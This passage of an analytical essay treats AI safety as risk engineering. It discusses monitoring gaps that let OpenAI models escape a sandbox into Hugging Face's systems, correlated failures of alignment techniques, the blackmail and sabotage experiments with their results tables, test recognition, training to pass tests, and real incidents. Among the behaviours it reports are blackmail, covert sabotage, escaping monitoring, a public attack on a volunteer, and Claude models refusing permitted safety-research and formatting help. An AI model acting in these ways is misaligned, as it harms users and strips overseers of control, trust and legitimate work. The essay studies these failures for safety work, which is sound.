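or 39 percent. Almost any engineer would call the mistake obvious, and it would still happen about two times in five. The sum treats the teams as independent, which they aren't quite, since they read the same papers and hire each other's staff.

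The essay argues that easy problems deserve attention because they could cause a disaster before the hard ones arise. Some readers will object that easy problems are a distraction, since the hard ones will kill everyone later. The essay compares this to worrying about the drop while crossing a canyon on a tightrope, then falling at the first step because nobody checked the knots.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts a failure of roughly this kind at the company in 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

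OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". He explained that monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI had expected this class of failure. It warned in its April 2025 framework that models able to get round sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to deal with every other risk.

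What OpenAI got wrong was where the failure would start. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. This is the forester's bargain with a faulty map. The economy made some sense, because the expanded monitoring takes about 20 percent on top of the computing power it watches over. Since the incident OpenAI has required it for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

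As with the missing door bolts, an ordinary failure is much stronger evidence of weak basic defences than a strange one would be, although one incident can't establish the state of a whole industry. For now, AI companies' defences look more like those of the company networks in Verizon's figures than like those designed into airliners.

AI safeguards may also take longer to mature. Aircraft designers spent decades learning about hazards that mostly stayed the same, whereas each new AI model changes the hazard. If a sandbox stops 99.9 percent of one model's escape attempts and 90 percent of its successor's, escapes become 100 times as common even though the sandbox is the same. The change can be sudden. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could break into a range that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed to breach. Good results with one generation of models may therefore be weak evidence of how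 safeguards will perform with the next.

### Ten layers or one

AI companies try to avoid relying on a single defence. OpenAI describes its approach as three safeguards that reinforce one another: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. How much protection these safeguards give depends on whether they fail independently.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) begin with an example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, and disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

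Real techniques will fall in between, but even a small overlap in their failures puts them close to the bad end. The formula for shared causes among backup generators also applies here. If a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 100. If only a hundredth do, it is about 1 in 1,000. The chance falls to one in a million only if no more than one failure in 100,000 comes from the shared cause.

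Dung and Mai then ask which causes real techniques might share. They consider seven:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback.** Another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
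- **Debate.** Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns inside the model that go with traits such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.
- **Scientist AI.** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

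For each technique they judge whether it could fail under seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much cost for safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
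| AIs collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

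The table leaves out three combinations that the paper marks as unclear. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which is not prone to deception or collusion according to its summary but may be prone to both, as its discussion suggests.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. A company that uses all three therefore has closer to one layer of protection than three. Debate and representation engineering each cover most of the other's weaknesses, but Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained through debate, and dangerous generalisation could make both techniques fail.

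They draw the conclusion that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails at different times. A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that models learn early to fake good behaviour. If they do, each of three similar techniques fails 90 percent of the time, and otherwise each fails 10 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is

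*0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.037*

Now replace one of them with a technique that fails 30 percent of the time whether or not models are faking. On its own it is about half as good, since the technique it replaces fails only 14 percent of the time overall. Yet the chance that all three fail drops to

*0.05 × 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.015*

which is a cut of about 60 percent.

Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis exploratory. The entries are their own judgements, with some support from experiments, and a shared condition means only that two techniques could fail together. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, testing and containment, which may well fail for other reasons. Disconnecting a cable, for example, works equally well whether or not a model's good behaviour was sincere.

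Those outer layers may not be independent either. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It sees this as the way for all three safeguards to keep pace with rising capability, and there may be no practical alternative. But if the models guarding the sandbox had the same training as the models inside it, a flaw in that training could weaken every layer at once.

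A common cause can also come from outside. In one scenario on GreaterWrong, a war or a pandemic pushes many AI systems at once into circumstances unlike anything in their training. The systems fail together, and the people who would normally notice are busy with the crisis. Company records from quiet years would still show oversight working very well.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Engineers in older industries would try to combine all this into a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each group of failure paths leads to a loss and adds up the results. Such assessments are still at an early stage for AI. The STPA study of an imaginary AI company, for instance, did not rank the dangers it found.

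OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it expresses these estimates as tiers of capability where practicable. A tier is useful, but it is closer to one factor in a risk calculation than to the result. The bridge formula multiplied the number of passing ships by four other quantities, and the strength of the ships was only part of one of them. A calculation for cyberattacks would similarly need the number of people who want to attack, how many of them get past the safeguards, and how well the targets defend themselves. The same model could be fairly safe with 200 vetted users and dangerous with 200 million anonymous ones. OpenAI partly addresses this by considering a model's distribution when it chooses safeguards.

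Multiplying the factors has its own problems. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations often take each component's failure rate from its manufacturer, multiply these small numbers together, and ignore the risk because the result is tiny. An AI company that estimates how often its own monitoring fails is in a similar position to the manufacturer.

The measurements can mislead too. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that chose which American patients should get extra care, using past medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had incurred lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. OpenAI's automated tests also measure stand-ins for the abilities that worry the company, so it treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do and brings in human experts and outside testers.

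In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument about the risk, backed by evidence. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

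A safety case handles undescribed paths to disaster better than a list of threats does. A path missing from the list counts as zero risk, but a reviewer of a safety case can still ask what would stop it. If nothing would, the case is weaker.

Safety cases can be wrong. Suppose one puts the chance of a catastrophe from a training run at one in a million, but has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed case leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The formula of Ord and colleagues gives an overall chance of about 1 in 20,000, some fifty times the stated figure. As with the colliders, a second argument from different evidence would help more than further support for the first. For example, a safety case could usefully combine an argument that the model has no tendency to leave with an argument that it has no way to leave. Somebody would need to keep testing the second claim, because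 the models that reached Hugging Face were also supposed to have no way to leave.

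## Artificial test scenarios and real AI incidents

To argue that a model has no tendency to leave, a company needs to know what the model does when it has the chance. Waiting for real opportunities is risky, so researchers create artificial ones. Many of these scenarios are about as far-fetched as a badly placed label bringing down a bridge, and critics object that alarming results from them prove little.

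### An affair in the inbox

The best-known of these experiments is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They placed 16 models from several companies, one at a time, in situations like this:

> An AI with access to a fictional company's email reads that an executive is about to replace it with another system. It also reads that the executive is having an affair.

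Most of the models threatened to expose the affair. The rates below come from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and the news site iAfrica.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adjusted test) | 12% |
| o3 (adjusted test) | 9% |
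| o4-mini (adjusted test) | 1% |

The researchers adjusted the test for o3 and o4-mini because those models had misread the original instructions. Nolan calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest, which is true only if the adjusted tests are excluded.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial. "We forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," they wrote, and they noted that a real workplace usually offers other options. In a harsher version, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models cancelled it when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. The researchers called this scenario "extremely contrived" and thought its combination of events was even less likely than the one in the blackmail scenario.

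### What went wrong with the talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a July 2025 paper from a group at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares such experiments to an embarrassing episode in psychology, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people thought a breakthrough was near. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

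Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend:

- **Anecdotes.** GPT-4 famously deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
- **Missing controls.** In one study researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. That may show only that models follow instructions.
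- **Unclear theory.** A model with conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver, which sounds sinister. It might waver just as much between two desserts.
- **Loaded language.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming". An actor who plays a gangster well is not therefore likely to break anyone's legs.

Summerfield and colleagues single out the blackmail study. Its scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so nobody could tell how the model would have behaved in a less contrived scenario. They still think scheming is possible in principle, and they want better experiments because the stakes are high.

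One defence is that these studies are existence proofs. Researchers who found a model lying about insider trading in a simulated firm described their own work that way. An existence proof shows that models can do such things, so it is a reason to include that class of failure in a threat model. But a planner also needs to know how often such failures happen, and an existence proof can't establish that. Most of the other replies have been new experiments with more controls.

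### Three meanings of "contrived"

People who call an AI experiment contrived may mean that the situation is rare, that the researchers pushed the model into misbehaving, or that the model could detect that it was being tested.

The rarity of a test scenario is not evidence against the result. Carmakers crash cars squarely into concrete blocks, which few drivers do, to learn how the car holds up. Rarity does reduce how often the behaviour will cause harm, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one task in a million offers an opportunity for blackmail. A model that takes 80 percent of its opportunities would blackmail eight people a day, while one that takes 1 percent would blackmail one person every ten days. The first model would blackmail 80 times as many people as the second however rare the opportunities were.

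A test result is weaker evidence when the scenario pushes the model toward blackmail. If the model's only alternative to blackmail is failure, and it has been told that failure is unacceptable, the blackmail may be a kind of obedience. Researchers can check by removing the pressures one at a time. Suppose the blackmail rate falls from 80 percent to 2 percent once the model can email the chief executive instead. That would show that the model tends to blackmail when it has no other way to avoid failure, which is worth knowing, but that it rarely chooses blackmail over an ordinary complaint.

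The result is also less reliable if the model recognizes the test. It might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nobody in a simulation can get hurt.

### What newer models do

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original blackmail test. But Anthropic did not trust the test for Haiku 4.5, and withheld its full results on a wider set of such scenarios because the model had so often mentioned that it was being tested (quoted in Willison (2025)).

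Lynch returned to the subject in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which ran newer models 20 times each through several invented workplaces. In one, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a payment to himself. In a third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result.

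| What the researchers counted | Most frequent offender | Models that never did it |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly altering the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | 10 of 12 |
| Altering company records to hide the payment | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | 2 of 13 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | 6 of 13 |

Open interference was much more common than secret sabotage. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

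The table is a poor ranking of models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so the search may have missed the failures of a model with a low score. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that misbehaved 14 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no misbehavior. The results also depended on how hard the scenario pushed the model. Earlier versions of the last scenario, which had a more active human go-between, produced more leaks from Claude Opus 4.5.

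One of their experiments does have the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. An AI judge read 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how developers would use the labels.

| What would happen to the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
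|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" examples train future models not to comply that way | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must account for the difference. When the instructions mentioned no consequence, 27.8 percent of Mythos Preview's labels were wrong, mostly because it treated an ethical refusal as a kind of compliance. Defining the labels more strictly cut its errors in the first row to 6.7 percent, but it then mostly declined to give a label.

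The task is also fairly ordinary, since companies already use AI judges to sort training data. The choice of transcripts was less neutral because they concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat as moral issues. AI judges from other companies made far fewer errors, but they might do worse on a different set of transcripts.

### Could the model tell?

Researchers measure whether models recognize tests in two main ways. They can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can also show the model transcripts and ask which ones came from tests. This gives something closer to an upper bound, because a model that can't identify tests when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

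The second method shows that models are getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations, and scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores depend on which real conversations are used, because models rated those written by Claude as more lifelike than others.

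Unprompted mentions vary much more, as these results from 2025 and 2026 show. The last row comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how hints about a user's preferences affect answers.

| Model and test | How often it mentioned a test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during its training | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
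| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the disputed experiment | 12 of 20 runs | Lynch and colleagues |
| 15 models, hints about preferences | Under 5% in every condition for 11 of them | *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* |

Models seem to recognize the dramatic scenarios as tests, but not the dull ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that models very rarely mentioned being tested when the test was whether they would exploit loopholes in a task. The problem persists in newer models, though. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

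It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. The zero was therefore partly due to the model recognising the test, but 7 percent is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96 percent. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models after such suppression. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it also improved on parts of the assessment where it could not tell a test from real use. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, unless the suppression left much of the recognition intact.

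Other studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one in which the effect varied from model to model, and another in which adding or removing remarks about a test barely changed the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs that mentioned a test and 4 of the 8 that didn't, a difference too small to mean much. This uncertainty can prevent an assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

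### Making a test look like work

Summerfield's colleagues at the AI Security Institute have tried to build tests that models can't recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working as a research assistant inside the company. They started from Petri, a tool in which one AI plays the users and the computer system around another. On its own, Petri tended to generate suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output, so the researchers copied the real agent's tools and the way it handles information.

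They then ran ordinary programming tasks through the imitation and asked models to distinguish the results from records of their own staff's work. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still pick out the test. They often cited the high stakes, which were unlike anything in the staff's ordinary work.

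Souly and colleagues distinguish a fake-looking environment, which better engineering can fix, from a suspicious task, which it may not be able to fix. A suspicious task is less of a problem than it seems, because a real opportunity for sabotage would look suspicious too. Suppose a model meets 99 staged opportunities for every real one, and all of them are equally realistic. If it treated every opportunity as a test, it would be right 99 percent of the time and wrong about the real one. Its behaviour in the tests would then be a good guide to its behaviour in the real case, including any bad behaviour that came from assuming nobody could get hurt.

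Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In the main scenarios, the AI running the simulation was even instructed to tempt them into it. The researchers also varied the pressures separately, as the second meaning of "contrived" requires. For example, telling a model that the research would alter the model itself made no overall difference to how often it refused to help. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

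The two newer Claude models refused to help with a lot of safety research, especially work on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice outside the tests, when the institute's own researchers asked for help. One of them had wanted to format the descriptions of these scenarios. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that a strange test can reveal behaviour that later occurs in real work.

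### Training for the exam

Once a company has a test for blackmail, it can train models to pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this. The attempts ran into the same selection effect as better locks on a front door, after which the remaining break-ins tend to come through other entrances.

Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1 percent.

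In the new examples, a user faced the dilemma instead of the model, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model faced no temptation and could only talk. This training matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour.

| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None of these methods | 22% |
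| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model on cases like the test can suppress misconduct on the test without reducing it in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

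A made-up case shows how misleading the test can become. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22 percent of all tempting situations, and one such situation in ten resembles the test. Training that works perfectly on those and does nothing elsewhere brings the test score to zero, but the overall rate falls only to

*0.9 × 22% = 19.8%*

The company has removed a tenth of the problem and can no longer detect the rest. Any remaining misconduct will occur in situations unlike the test, so it will surprise people who relied on the score.

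Teaching an AI the reasons for good behavior doesn't depend on guessing which temptation will arise. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversation. A dramatic scenario with email and tools may therefore have led Claude to act like the AIs in fiction. Consistent with this, misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This partly supports the comparison with an actor, but an AI playing a villain can still do harm if it has access to someone's real email.

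The effects of the advice extended beyond the look-alike cases, but nobody knows how far. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their audits don't cover.

### Five incidents

Real incidents offer a different check on strange scenarios. These five from 2025 and 2026 are all fairly well documented.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. This was an ordinary mistake that human programmers had been making for decades. AI researchers had long described this kind of accident, often using the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it to be careful.

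Claude Mythos Preview made similar mistakes in 2026. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes how the model stopped everyone's evaluations when it was supposed to stop only one, and how it posted confidential code on a public website. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Researchers had studied this kind of behaviour for years under the name specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a task but not its intention.

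The strangest of the five began when a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, rejected some code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. As Lynch and colleagues recount, the agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to press him into changing his mind. Someone might have put it like this a year earlier:

> A chart-drawing project turns down a computer program's contribution, and the program tries to ruin a volunteer's reputation.

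*Agentic Misalignment* had described this class of behaviour, in which an agent puts personal pressure on someone who stands in its way. Unlike the paper's scenario, the incident involved no affair or threat of replacement, and no researcher had closed off alternatives such as improving the code or offering it to another project. In this case at least, the objection that only a contrived scenario would produce such behaviour was wrong.

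The other two incidents happened at OpenAI. The first was the escape into Hugging Face's systems, a kind of failure that OpenAI had foreseen. In the second, in September 2026, one of the company's research models gained limited access to the internet.

| Incident | Mundane or strange | Earlier description of its class |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Mundane | Agents that damage what nobody told them to protect |
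| Stopped evaluations and published code | Mundane | Specification gaming |
| Attack on a volunteer | Strange | The blackmail experiment |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Familiar weakness, surprising target | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
| Internet access at OpenAI | Mundane by then | The same framework and the earlier escape |

Someone had already described each class of incident, and only one of the five paths would clearly have sounded far-fetched. This is roughly what the maturity condition predicts for a field whose basic defences still fail often, but five incidents are far too few to confirm it.

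The five incidents are also a selected sample. All became public because a company disclosed them or somebody affected complained, so an AI that quietly succeeded in deceiving its users would not be on the list. The matches with earlier scenarios are weak evidence of foresight, because people have published so many AI scenarios that almost any incident would probably resemble one. The table also leaves out every scenario that hasn't come true. A fairer comparison would take all the scenarios published by a fixed date, such as the end of 2024, and have people who don't know about later incidents sort them into classes. Researchers could then count how many classes had produced an incident by the end of 2026, and how many incidents fitted none of them.
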